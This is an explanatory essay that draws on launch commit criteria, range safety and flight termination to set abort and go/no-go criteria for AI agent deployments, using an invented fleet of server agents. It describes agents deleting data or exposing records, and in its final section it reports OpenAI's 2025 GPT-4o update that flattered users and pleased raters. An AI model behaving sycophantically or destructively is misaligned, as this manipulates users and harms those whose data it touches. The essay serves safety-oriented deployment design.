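# Designing abort criteria for AI deployments from launch commit and flight termination practice

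## What launch commit criteria and flight termination are

Launch commit criteria are the conditions that must hold before a rocket may lift off. Engineers write them before the countdown begins, and they cover factors such as wind, lightning, temperature and engine health. Flight termination means cutting a rocket's thrust or destroying it in flight because it has become a danger to people on the ground. Range safety, the organisation that protects the public from a launch, has the power to do this. It is separate from the team that wants the mission to succeed.

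Both ideas have more general versions. A go/no-go criterion is a condition that must hold before anyone starts a system or gives it more access. An abort is a change of aim, from completing a task to ending it with the least harm, and flight termination is one kind of abort. Companies that run AI systems also have to decide what must be true before a system starts and what should make someone stop it. Launch teams have been making these decisions under pressure for decades, though not all of their practice carries over because rockets and software differ.

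### One launch, from countdown to orbit

The countdown for Artemis II, which took off on April 1, 2026 with four astronauts bound for a trip around the Moon, shows where a launch can be stopped. It ran for about two days. NASA's published timeline uses two clocks. "L minus" is the real time left until liftoff, while "T minus" counts through the planned steps and stops whenever the team pauses, which is called a hold. Several holds were planned so that late work would not disrupt the schedule, including one of 2 hours 45 minutes before fuelling and one of 30 minutes near the end. A scrub ends the launch attempt for that day.

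Almost eleven hours before liftoff, the team made its first big go/no-go decision, on whether to start filling the tanks. That decision depends partly on the weather. NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* forbid fuelling if the forecast chance of lightning within 5 nautical miles is above 20%. Other limits apply to liftoff. The rocket may not launch through rain, for instance, or after the air at two set heights has stayed above 94.5 degrees Fahrenheit for 30 minutes. Some rules have exceptions. Lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path means a 30-minute wait, unless certain readings of cloud distance and electric field are good enough.

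At 5 p.m., less than an hour and a half before the launch window opened, NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) reported that the Eastern Range, which handles launches from Florida's Space Coast, had a fault in its communication with the flight termination system. The rocket might still have flown perfectly, but the launch was "no-go" without assurance that the ground could send the signal to destroy it if it veered off course. Engineers found a way to verify the hardware and had resolved the issue by 5:15. They also looked into a battery sensor on the crew's escape system that read hotter than expected, decided that the sensor was probably at fault, and carried on.

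At 6:19 the team extended the last hold to finish its preparations. Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson then polled the team and got a unanimous "go", and the final ten minutes of the countdown began.

The team's options narrow during those ten minutes. With six minutes left, it can hold for as long as the launch window allows. Between six minutes and 90 seconds, it can hold for at most three minutes, and a longer stop sends the clock back to ten minutes. In the last 90 seconds, any stop sends the clock back to ten minutes, if enough of the window remains. An automated sequencer takes over about 30 seconds before liftoff, and from then on any problem that stops the count is a scrub. The crew's escape system becomes active 5 minutes 20 seconds before liftoff, and the flight termination system becomes active 4 minutes 30 seconds before liftoff.

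The main engines start 6.36 seconds before liftoff. The solid-fuel boosters light at zero, and nobody can switch them off once they burn, so those six seconds are the last chance to keep the rocket on the ground. Artemis II did not need that chance, but NASA's *STS-41D and the First Space Shuttle Launch Pad Abort* describes six engine cutoffs on the pad with earlier crews, one in the Gemini programme in 1965 and five with the Space Shuttle. In August 1994 computers stopped the shuttle Endeavour 1.9 seconds before liftoff because a sensor in one engine's turbine showed a temperature above the limit in the launch commit criteria. In two of the other Shuttle cases, investigators traced the cutoff to a faulty sensor. Stopping can also be dangerous. After the first Shuttle cutoff, in June 1984, an invisible hydrogen fire broke out at the back of the vehicle. The astronauts stayed inside for a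 while, and if they had left at once they would have run through the flames.

After liftoff, crew escape is the way to save the astronauts. A tower of solid-fuel motors sits on top of Orion, the capsule that carries them. According to NASA's *Launch Abort System*, the tower can activate within milliseconds and pull the capsule from rest to 400–500 miles per hour in two seconds, fast enough to outrun the rocket underneath. The tower is no longer needed once the rocket has cleared most of the atmosphere, and on Artemis II the plan was to drop it 3 minutes 13 seconds after liftoff. After that, the engines of the service module (the section behind the capsule) would have handled an abort.

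Flight termination also covers the climb, when range safety could have sent the destruct signal if the rocket had left its course. The core stage's engines were due to shut down after about eight minutes, and burns by the upper stage would then raise the orbit. The Eastern Range is responsible for public safety until orbital insertion, which US regulations define as the moment when the lowest point of the vehicle's orbit is at least 70 nautical miles up, allowing for drag. Below that, a rocket that loses thrust falls back fairly soon and may land in a populated area.

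### Whom each stop protects

A stop can serve the public, the crew or the mission, and these interests often conflict. US commercial launch rules strictly separate the public from the crew. *Part 401—Organization and Definitions*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), defines the public as people who are not involved in supporting the launch, including visitors to the site. It defines "flight abort", its term for a controlled ending to a flight, as a way to limit hazards to public safety and property. The definition does not mention saving the crew or the mission.

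Holds and scrubs can protect the mission, the crew and people on the ground, since a rocket that stays on the pad can still launch later. Engine cutoff on the pad mostly protects the crew and the vehicle. Crew escape and flight termination both give up the mission, the first to save the astronauts and the second to save people on the ground. Flight termination does nothing for the crew, who need to be clear of the rocket by then.

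When a Delta II rocket failed in Florida on January 17, 1997, the protections for the public worked. One of its nine strap-on boosters broke, and within 23 seconds the whole vehicle was gone. Lloyd (2005), in *A Tale of Two Failures*, a briefing from NASA's safety office, reports that an automatic system destroyed the first stage and officers on the ground sent commands to destroy the second and third. All the hazardous debris fell inside the lines that range safety had drawn beforehand. Range safety had also written launch commit criteria that ruled out weather in which a toxic cloud would reach people, so the cloud from the accident drifted out to sea. Nobody was hurt, though the accident did $429,000 of damage to property, including employees' cars. The range had a new rule about keeping cars away, but no one had enforced it. Lloyd credits the outcome partly to a safety system that was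 independent of mission success.

### False aborts, missed aborts and latency

A false abort stops a system that would have done no harm. One example is Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket, launched from New Zealand in May 2017. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 km, a contractor's ground equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket, and range safety officials terminated the flight. Rocket Lab's review, as reported by SpaceNews, found that the contractor had not switched on error correction, so the position data arrived badly corrupted. The company's own receivers had good data showing that the rocket was healthy and on its planned path. This is the company's own account, but it also replayed the recorded radio signals through correctly configured equipment, and the problem went away. The officials don't seem to have made a mistake, because they had no reliable data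 on where the rocket was and followed their procedures for that case.

A missed abort is a failure to stop a system that goes on to do harm. On its first flight, in February 1996, China's Long March 3B veered off course almost immediately and hit a hillside 22 seconds after launch. The official toll was six dead and 57 injured. Some personal accounts put the deaths above 100, but Chen, in *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)*, argues from the size of the nearest village and its later growth that hundreds of deaths are very unlikely. Lloyd mentions conflicting reports about whether the rocket had a flight termination system. Chen writes that it did, but that on launches from this site the system could not destroy the rocket during the first 15 seconds, to protect the launch pad. That left seven seconds in which someone could have sent the command, and nobody knows for certain why it never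 came. A command at second 16 might not have saved everyone, since the debris would still have fallen somewhere.

Latency is the time from the violation of a limit until the stop has taken effect. In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship left its expected path on its first full test flight, and its automatic safety system issued a destruct command. A letter from the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches in the US, describes an "unexpected delay" between the activation of the system and the breakup of the rocket, but gives no figure for it (FAA, 2023). SpaceX said that all the detonators had fired as expected, as Aerospace America reported. By that account, the rocket was still intact after the charges had gone off, and that extra time counts towards the latency. The corrective actions after the accident included more analysis and testing of the safety system.

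### AI agents and the decisions about them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions rather than giving a single answer. In most agents, a language model receives a description of the task and produces an action, such as a computer command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next action. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops the agent. An operator can run many copies of one agent at the same time, each on its own task. The copies share a model, so a flaw in one is probably present in all of them.

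A deployment is the use of such a system for real work, by particular people and with particular permissions. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that puts it to work. One company may be both. Many leading developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets out in advance which dangerous abilities the developer will test its models for, what results would be too dangerous, and which safeguards it must then have in place. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

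In this example, a company runs 2,000 copies of an AI agent to maintain its customers' servers. The company and its figures are invented. Each copy takes 50 actions an hour, or one every 72 seconds, which a person could just about follow. Together the copies take 100,000 actions an hour, or about 28 every second, which is too fast for anyone to follow. Most of the actions are routine, such as installing an update, deleting old log files or restarting a frozen program. But an agent that can delete old files can also delete a customer's database, and perhaps the backups with it. It could also take an online shop down for a day, or change a setting that exposes private records to anyone on the internet.

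A false abort occurs if a monitor wrongly flags a routine clean-up as an attack and stops all the copies, which may leave some servers halfway through an update and unable to start. If the copies keep deleting data while every monitor shows normal readings, that is a missed abort. With a latency of one minute, the copies take about 1,667 more actions before a stop takes effect.

The company has five main decisions to make about its agent, and most of them have a rough counterpart in a launch.

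| Decision | In the example | Nearest point in a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Letting the agent work on customers' servers for the first time | The final go/no-go poll |
| Wider access | Letting it delete files, when before it could only read them | The separate "go" for fuelling, which adds a new hazard |
| Continued running | Checking, hour by hour, that it should carry on | The climb to orbit, with range safety watching |
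| Withdrawal | Taking away its access, or stopping every copy at once (a fleet halt) | Flight termination |
| Restart | Deciding whether the copies may go back to work after a stop | A new attempt after a scrub or an engine cutoff |

The comparison is weakest for restarts, because a company can switch its agents back on in minutes, while a rocket that range safety has destroyed will never fly again. The Shuttle's engine cutoffs are a closer comparison. After a cutoff in August 1994, workers rolled Endeavour back to its assembly building and replaced all three main engines, although only one had triggered the alarm, and the Shuttle flew six weeks later.

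## Deciding who is protected and how much risk is allowed

US rules fix how much risk people may bear before a launch company draws the lines its rocket may not cross, because the right place for a line depends on that amount. A line closer to a city gives a drifting rocket more time to recover and means destroying fewer rockets that would have done no harm, but it exposes the city to more debris if the rocket fails. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), a guide for launch companies, lists compliance with the fixed risk criteria as the first purpose of a flight safety limit, which is a boundary on position, speed or another measured quantity that requires an abort if crossed. If a company drew its lines first, it could choose the ones that suited its rocket and then call the resulting risk acceptable.

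The amount of risk allowed is a choice. *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* (Wilde, 2019) traces it to a letter about the Florida site that Congress authorised in 1949 and that became the Eastern Range. The Secretary of Defense wrote that missile tests there would be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead". Today's limit on the total risk from a launch is about a third of the most that this comparison could justify. Regulators can also change their limits. In October 2026, as launches were becoming more frequent, the FAA dropped a rolling limit on the risk that space debris poses to aircraft (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy*).

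### The US criteria

The limits in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* apply to each commercial launch and depend on who or what is in danger. A casualty in these rules is a person who is seriously injured or dies.

| Who or what | Measure | Limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected number of casualties | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
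| Neighbouring operations personnel as a group | Expected number of casualties | 0.0002 (2 in 10,000) |
| Any one of those personnel | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aircraft | Probability of a hit by dangerous debris | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Assets critical to the national interest | Probability of losing their function | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload |

Neighbouring operations personnel have essential work to do at or beside the launch site but no part in the launch. They are allowed to bear more risk than other members of the public. The table does not include the rocket's crew.

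The public needs both a collective and an individual limit. If the only limit were an individual risk of one in a million, a launch could expose a million people to that risk and cause one casualty on average, which is 10,000 times the collective limit. A collective limit alone could leave a single household under the flight path with nearly all of the risk.

### Assuming that the failure happens

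Both of these measures multiply the harm from a failure by its probability. A failure that would injure hundreds of people can therefore pass if an engineer estimates that it is rare enough. To close that gap, the rules add a measure called conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a given failure happens. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) gives the formula:

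conditional expected casualties = expected casualties from the failure ÷ probability of the failure

Dividing by the probability removes it from the result. The operator normally calculates the figure for every type of failure and every second of flight, counting only people in areas that nobody involved in the launch controls. It has to include every "reasonably foreseeable" failure, a phrase that sets no minimum probability and covers anything a methodical review of the whole system would identify. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from flight abort, because it is used to decide whether the rocket needs a stopping system and how good that system must be.

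If the highest figure is above 0.01, the rocket needs a highly reliable flight safety system. The onboard part must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning the evidence must support, with 95% confidence, a claim that it would work at least 999 times in 1,000. Any part on the ground must separately meet the same standard. Between 0.001 and 0.01, engineers must design the system so that no credible fault increases the risk to the public, and must test it beyond the conditions they expect in flight. They don't have to meet a reliability figure, although the FAA proposed one of 0.975 in 2019. At 0.001 or below, the rocket may not need a flight safety system if it meets the collective and individual limits without one.

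In an invented example, a rocket's path runs past a town of 10,000 people. A steering failure would break the rocket into 100 dangerous fragments, each with a 2% chance of landing in the town. A fragment that landed there would have a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring any given resident. On average, two fragments would land in the town (100 × 0.02), and each would cause 0.01 casualties (10,000 × 0.000001). The conditional expected casualties are 0.02, so the rocket needs a highly reliable stopping system.

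Suppose the rocket threatens the town for 100 seconds, with the same consequences throughout, and the chance of a steering failure during that time is 1 in 1,000. The expected casualties are 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, a fifth of the collective limit. Each resident's own risk is two in a billion. The rocket would therefore meet both limits for this town without a stopping system, and only the conditional figure shows that it needs one.

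A chance of 1 in 1,000 is plausible only for a rocket with a good record. Wilde puts the failure probability of the most reliable expendable rockets at about 1% per launch, and that of a new rocket from an experienced manufacturer at about 30% on its first launches. Inexperienced developers have failed about twice as often. If the invented rocket were new and the chance of a steering failure near the town were 30 times higher, the expected casualties would rise to 0.0006, six times the collective limit. The conditional figure would still be 0.02. A stopping system that worked 99.9% of the time, and kept all debris away from the town whenever it worked, would reduce the expected casualties to 0.0000006.

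The conditional figure varies by place. If only 1,000 people lived in the same area, it would be 0.002, and the less demanding standard would apply. With 400 people, it would be 0.0008, and this criterion would not require the rocket to have a stopping system.

### Why a low probability is not enough

The usual reason for distrusting a low failure probability is that nobody knows it well. According to Wilde, the failure probability is typically the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of public risk, and a new rocket has no record to check it against. Engineers know more about the consequences, which depend on factors such as the number of fragments, the wind and where people live.

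When the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003, nobody on the ground was hurt, although searchers recovered about 90,000 pieces of debris. A study commissioned by the accident investigators found that, given where and when the shuttle broke up, the chance of at least one casualty on the ground had been about one in five. The lack of injuries, which some people called a miracle, was therefore the most likely result. If Columbia had come down one orbit later and scattered its debris over Houston, the chance of a casualty would have been between 89% and 98%.

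The 0.01 threshold comes from aviation. A fatal crash of a small private or business aircraft in the US kills an average of about 0.01 people on the ground. The FAA counted 12,644 such crashes between 1982 and 2019, of which 117 killed someone on the ground. The threshold below which a rocket may need no stopping system is ten times stricter.

Airliners would fail this test badly. In Wilde's figures for 1984 to 2013, an airline accident killed an average of 0.9 people on the ground. Airliners may still fly over cities because they had only about three accidents per ten million departures. The launch rules also allow a low probability of failure to excuse severe consequences, but only if the operator has a record that proves it. An operator can satisfy the requirement on catastrophic failures with this "demonstrated reliability", though the FAA expected that at first only aircraft carrying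 rockets would qualify. To demonstrate the failure rate of small aircraft, about 8 in a million flights, an operator would need 87,000 flights without a failure, and even that gives only 50% confidence.

Conditional expected casualties are still an average, so they can hide the worst cases. A 1% chance of injuring one person and a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring 100 people both come to 0.01 expected casualties. The FAA will also consider a curve that shows the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on, though it warns that the curve may take much more work.

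Companies also disagree about how to calculate the risk. Some read the rule on flight safety limits as requiring separate figures for flights that end in an abort and flights that stray too far, while others have counted only one. In November 2026 the FAA proposed a single average covering both, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). Another proposal would let operators skip the casualty calculation for vehicles that fall from orbit naturally, if they can show that the pieces would be too small and scattered to injure several people at once. Neither proposal is in force, and the public can comment until December 9. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a broader overhaul of launch licensing is due in 2027.

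### What AI developers use instead

AI safety frameworks rarely state how much risk is acceptable. Most rely on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. If a model reaches it, the developer has to protect the model better against theft and misuse.

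Capability thresholds resemble the use of conditional expected casualties to set the required quality of a rocket's stopping system. Both start from the harm that could occur and require better protection as that harm grows. But the launch rules also limit the risk that remains once the protection is in place, and capability thresholds usually do not.

When AI frameworks and laws give numbers, they usually describe the size of a disaster. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets lower thresholds for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither document sets a maximum probability for such an event. The European Union's code of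 practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk and justify which ones they accept, but lets them choose the levels.

Tests may also fail to show clearly whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of the company's trials, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as people who had only the internet. Anthropic said it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had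 for earlier models, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

Some of those safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons. Others made the model harder to steal, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held it. Launch teams also treat missing assurance as a reason not to proceed, as they did when the Eastern Range lost confidence in its link to Artemis II's flight termination system. Anthropic responded more mildly, releasing the model with more protection instead of holding it back.

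Anthropic applied another threshold in November 2026, this time based on a forecast. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On November 10 Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. In the amendment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

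Five days earlier, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

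Acting on a forecast, rather than waiting for proof, gives a company time to prepare before the danger arrives. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, and a company under commercial pressure could just as well forecast that it will stay below a threshold.

### Whether AI needs numerical limits

The case for numerical risk limits is partly about who should set them. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe enough until society has agreed how much risk it will tolerate. Governments have not reached such an agreement, so AI companies have set the tolerances themselves, though their interest in selling AI makes them poorly suited to do so. The paper is mainly about military uses, but its argument applies to any company that writes its own thresholds and can later loosen them.

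Khlaaf and Myers West take as their model Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only measure risks, and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept them. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough if it does as well as the average person, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

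The case against numerical risk limits is that nobody can calculate risk reliably yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes risk limits as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate. It recommends that companies state how much risk they would accept, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds.

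Producing a usable estimate of launch risk takes a lot of work. For each type of failure and each short interval of flight, the FAA recommends simulating at least 300 failed trajectories, using data on winds, fragments and where people are. A developer estimating the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack has to guess how many people would try, how skilled they are and how much the model would help them. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, a limit of one in a million would be of little use.

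This objection is strong against limits on total risk but weaker against limits on the harm from a single failure. A company that runs server agents may have no idea how often they will go wrong, but it knows how many copies are running, how fast they act and what they have permission to change. It can therefore estimate roughly how much damage they could do before someone stops them, which makes a numerical limit practical now for that kind of deployment. For biological weapons, the consequences are nearly as uncertain as the probability, so capability thresholds seem better until the estimates improve.

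### The tolerance in the running example

The company with 2,000 server agents first decides to protect its customers and the people whose records are on the customers' servers. Its own lost working time does not count, just as the loss of a rocket does not count in the launch criteria. A harmful action is one that destroys a customer's data, takes a customer's service offline or exposes private records.

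The company then sets its tolerance at five harmful actions per incident, counted across all copies from the first harmful action until the stop has taken effect. The figure is illustrative and matches the number of damaged servers that the company's engineers can repair from backups in one working day. The count treats every harmful action alike, although exposed records are worse than a short outage because nobody can make them private again. A real company might set a separate, lower figure for harm that it cannot undo.

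Like conditional expected casualties, the tolerance assumes a failure has already happened, so the company cannot avoid it by arguing that its agents rarely go wrong. It is stricter in that it caps each incident rather than the average. Five actions are very few for a fleet that takes about 28 per second. Once the company has estimated how quickly a faulty fleet would do harm, it can convert the tolerance into a time limit.

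## Writing the go/no-go criteria for starting

The company's time limit applies only once its agents are running, so the company also has to decide what must be true before they start. Launch engineers write such conditions in a fixed form so that on launch day the team can compare a reading with a limit instead of arguing about what the limit should be.

### One Shuttle criterion, part by part

The air temperature rule in NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, the Space Shuttle's book of launch rules, covers five things that a criterion should specify: what to measure, the limits, when they apply, the reason for them, and whether anyone may waive them. A waiver is a recorded decision to proceed even though a criterion is not met.

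The team measures the air temperature at the launch pad in use. The launch weather officer supplies it as a five-minute average, together with wind speed and humidity. Because the rule fixes the place, the source and the averaging time, nobody can switch to another thermometer to get a reading they prefer.

The temperature limits change when fuelling starts. Before fuelling, the average temperature over the previous 24 hours must be at least 41.3 degrees Fahrenheit, and the temperature must not have dropped below 33 degrees at any time. Once fuelling starts, the Shuttle may not launch if the air has been above 99 degrees, or below a minimum, for more than 30 minutes in a row. The minimum comes from a table of wind speeds and humidities. It is 36 degrees in the strongest winds and higher in calm air, presumably because the cold fuel tank chills still air around the vehicle. If the humidity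 instrument fails, the team must use the column for the driest air, which has the highest minimums, so a missing reading makes the rule stricter.

The limits for a fuelled Shuttle apply from the start of fuelling at T minus 6 hours until T minus 5 minutes, when the team gives the "go" to start the auxiliary power units.

The rule also gives the basis for its numbers. The limits before fuelling reduce the chance of ice on the vehicle and the pad, rather than protecting any particular part. They also match the coldest 1% of days at the launch site, which engineers had used in assessing the design. The 33°F figure is the freezing point plus one degree for instrument error. Anyone who wants to change the limit can see its purpose and which assumption they would have to challenge.

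Nobody may waive the go/no-go rule. NASA lost the shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in 1986 after managers repeatedly waived a launch constraint on its booster joints.

A violation ends when the vehicle has gained more heat from warmer air and daylight than it lost while the air was too cold. A formula compares the two amounts, so a tired launch team doesn't have to judge for itself whether the vehicle has warmed up enough.

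Most other entries in the book follow a printed form. One of them covers the nitrogen that ground equipment blows into the Shuttle's rear compartment during fuelling, so that leaking hydrogen cannot build up there and burn. Two sensors measure the pressure, one in the supply duct and one where the duct meets the vehicle. NASA gives each sensor its own minimum and maximum, and lists the likely causes of each pattern of readings:

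| Duct sensor | Vehicle sensor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A leak, or a loss of flow |
| High | High | A blockage at or inside the vehicle, or too much flow |
| High | Low | A blockage between the two sensors |

The engineers chose the limits so that a real fault would trip the duct sensor first. If only the vehicle sensor shows a violation, that sensor is probably broken. A team that wants to launch will be tempted to blame the sensor, so it helps that the engineers worked out in advance when that would be right.

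This form has no line about waivers, and NASA did waive some of its criteria. In 2006, before the countdown for the next Shuttle flight began, it issued a waiver for the possible failure of a type of sensor that shuts down the engines if the fuel tank runs low. Bergin (2006), in *Waiver issued in event of ECO sensor failure*, reports documented disagreement inside NASA, with some people wanting to keep the rule that all four sensors must work. Deciding early gave them time to object, but it also meant the team would start the countdown with permission to ignore a failure that had not happened yet.

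### A lightning rule and the accidents behind it

A rocket can set off lightning that would not otherwise have occurred, because the vehicle and its exhaust form a long conductor through electrically charged air. Apollo 12 triggered lightning in 1969 and still reached the Moon, but an uncrewed rocket, Atlas-Centaur 67, was lost after triggering it in 1987. NASA (2023) cites both flights as background to its lightning standard, NASA-STD-4010A, which contains 35 requirements.

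The fifth requirement is the 30-minute wait after any lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path, which Artemis II also had to observe. The team may skip the wait only if three things are all true:

- The cloud that produced the lightning is more than 10 nautical miles from the flight path.
- At least one working field mill, an instrument that measures the electric field at the ground, stands within 5 nautical miles of each lightning discharge.
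- Every field reading within 5 nautical miles of the flight path, and at those field mills, has stayed below 1,000 volts per metre for at least 15 minutes.

The third condition is meaningful only if the second is met. Without a working field mill near the lightning, the absence of high readings would prove nothing, so the team has to wait the full 30 minutes.

The definition of "flight path" covers the planned route, its normal variations, and the places a malfunctioning rocket could reach while lightning might still damage an active flight safety system. It includes those places because the same storm could otherwise push a rocket off course and disable the system meant to destroy it.

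The standard requires the people who want to launch to show "clear and convincing evidence" that no criterion is violated. If it is unclear which of several rules applies to a cloud, they must apply all of them. They may not switch off an instrument to appear to meet a requirement. The weather team must report any lightning hazard that the rules do not mention, and the person with final authority then decides whether it is safe to launch.

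Unlike the Shuttle's weather rules, the standard has no general ban on waivers. A launch operator can propose a different rule but must show clearly that it is at least as safe. A NASA programme can also adapt the requirements with formal approval from the agency's technical authority.

According to NASA, no rocket launched in the United States has been struck by lightning or triggered it since the agency began applying these criteria rigorously after the 1987 accident. This is good evidence that the rules are strict enough, but it cannot show whether they are stricter than necessary. Experts have since loosened some that were over-cautious.

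### From the first review to the final "go"

For missions that NASA launches on commercial rockets, the approval process takes one to two months. NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005) sets out four steps:

1. **Launch vehicle readiness review, about 30 to 60 days before launch.** Managers go through the rocket's known problems and decide whether work to join it to the spacecraft can proceed.
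2. **Flight readiness review, 3 to 12 days before.** They close the questions left over from earlier reviews and decide whether final preparations can start.
3. **Launch readiness review, at least a day before.** They approve the start of the countdown and sign a certificate of flight readiness. The signatories include the mission director, the launch company, a range official, and the independent authorities for engineering and safety.
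4. **Final poll, about five minutes before.** The NASA launch manager asks each party in turn, and every one of them must say "Go" before the last part of the countdown, called the terminal count, can begin.

Once the terminal count starts, nobody can waive a mandatory constraint. If one is violated, the launch has to stop, however good the argument for an exception, because the minutes left are too few for people to check the evidence and disagree. The Shuttle programme also tried to settle open waivers and unresolved problems early. SpaceRef describes a review of them two days before launch. Anything left over went to a meeting 12 hours before launch, and if the managers could not resolve it there, NASA did not fuel the vehicle.

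At a fuelling rehearsal for Artemis II in February 2026, the team stopped the countdown at 5 minutes 15 seconds because of a hydrogen leak, and NASA moved the launch to March (Davenport, 2026, *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal, critical milestone to launch*). After a second rehearsal, engineers found a helium flow problem and took the rocket back to its assembly building to redesign a connector. John Honeycutt, the rocket's programme manager, said the purpose of the flight readiness review in March was "telling the risk story" (Astronomy, *Artemis 2 on track for April 1 launch*). Two days before liftoff, the mission management team declared Artemis II ready to go (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026, *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting*).

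The two faults on launch day show why a criterion needs a deadline. IBTimes UK's *NASA Artemis II Delayed?* reported that, while the Eastern Range could not be sure of its link to the flight termination system, a NASA commentator said the range was "no-go" but that this was not stopping the countdown. Continuing was reasonable because the rocket does not need to be destroyed while it is still on the pad, and the engineers could use the remaining time to find a solution.

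The deadline for the hot battery reading was more precise. Newsday reported that the countdown could not go past the six-minute mark unless NASA was confident in the batteries of the crew's escape system, which becomes available 40 seconds later. A deadline just before the step that depends on a condition gives engineers as much time as possible to check the condition, and stops the countdown from reaching that step if they haven't finished.

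A final poll is less useful if people need proof that something is wrong before they can say "no-go". It will miss cases in which someone only lacks evidence that all is well, as when the range doubted its link.

### The last check, with the engines running

Software handles most of the checking in the final minutes. The Shuttle's ground launch sequencer program compared readings with their limits and stopped the countdown if any was out of range. NASA listed the launch commit criteria as a source of the program's requirements. Engineers could program these checks because the criteria already specified numbers, units and periods, which a rule such as "the engines must be healthy" lacks.

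People could still hold the countdown. NASA specified seven points, from nine minutes to 31 seconds before liftoff, where it could stop, each just before an important step such as retracting the crew's walkway. If someone pressed a hold switch, the clock ran on to the next of these points and stopped there, which kept the vehicle from getting stuck halfway through a step. Range safety had its own hold switch, which worked until ten seconds before liftoff.

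Once the clock passed 31 seconds before liftoff, the launch team could no longer hold the Shuttle countdown. The ground sequencer treated any press of a hold switch as a cutoff, which ended the attempt. A member of the launch team could also call for a cutoff aloud, and the operator at the switch then had to activate the switch. The operator was not required to judge whether the caller was right.

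The Shuttle's onboard computers ran the final sequence. They started the three main engines about 6.6 seconds before liftoff and checked that each reached 90% of its rated thrust within about three seconds. They also monitored other readings, such as temperatures and valve positions. If anything was wrong, the computers shut down all three engines and did not light the boosters. The Shuttle flew 135 times and had five of these shutdowns, so about one in 28 launch attempts that reached engine start ended this way.

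Those attempts had already passed every earlier review and poll. Inspections can find a cracked part or a leaking seal, but some faults only appear when an engine runs. The computers could catch those faults in the seconds before booster ignition. In an AI deployment, the closest equivalent is a trial with a small number of users or machines before full release, which only helps if someone is measuring the right thing.

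### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

OpenAI ran such a trial in April 2025 and got a misleading result. It was updating GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks.

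Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, had experts talk to the model, ran safety tests for serious harms, and had a small group of users try the new version. Only some of these checks, including the safety tests, could directly block a release, and the safety tests mostly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI was also developing tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

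OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it chose to release it. It later said this was the wrong decision.

The update's popularity in the trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial counted such ratings too. OpenAI thinks the new signal probably helped make the model more agreeable, and a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in the trial. The testers' impressions were vague but more independent of the training.

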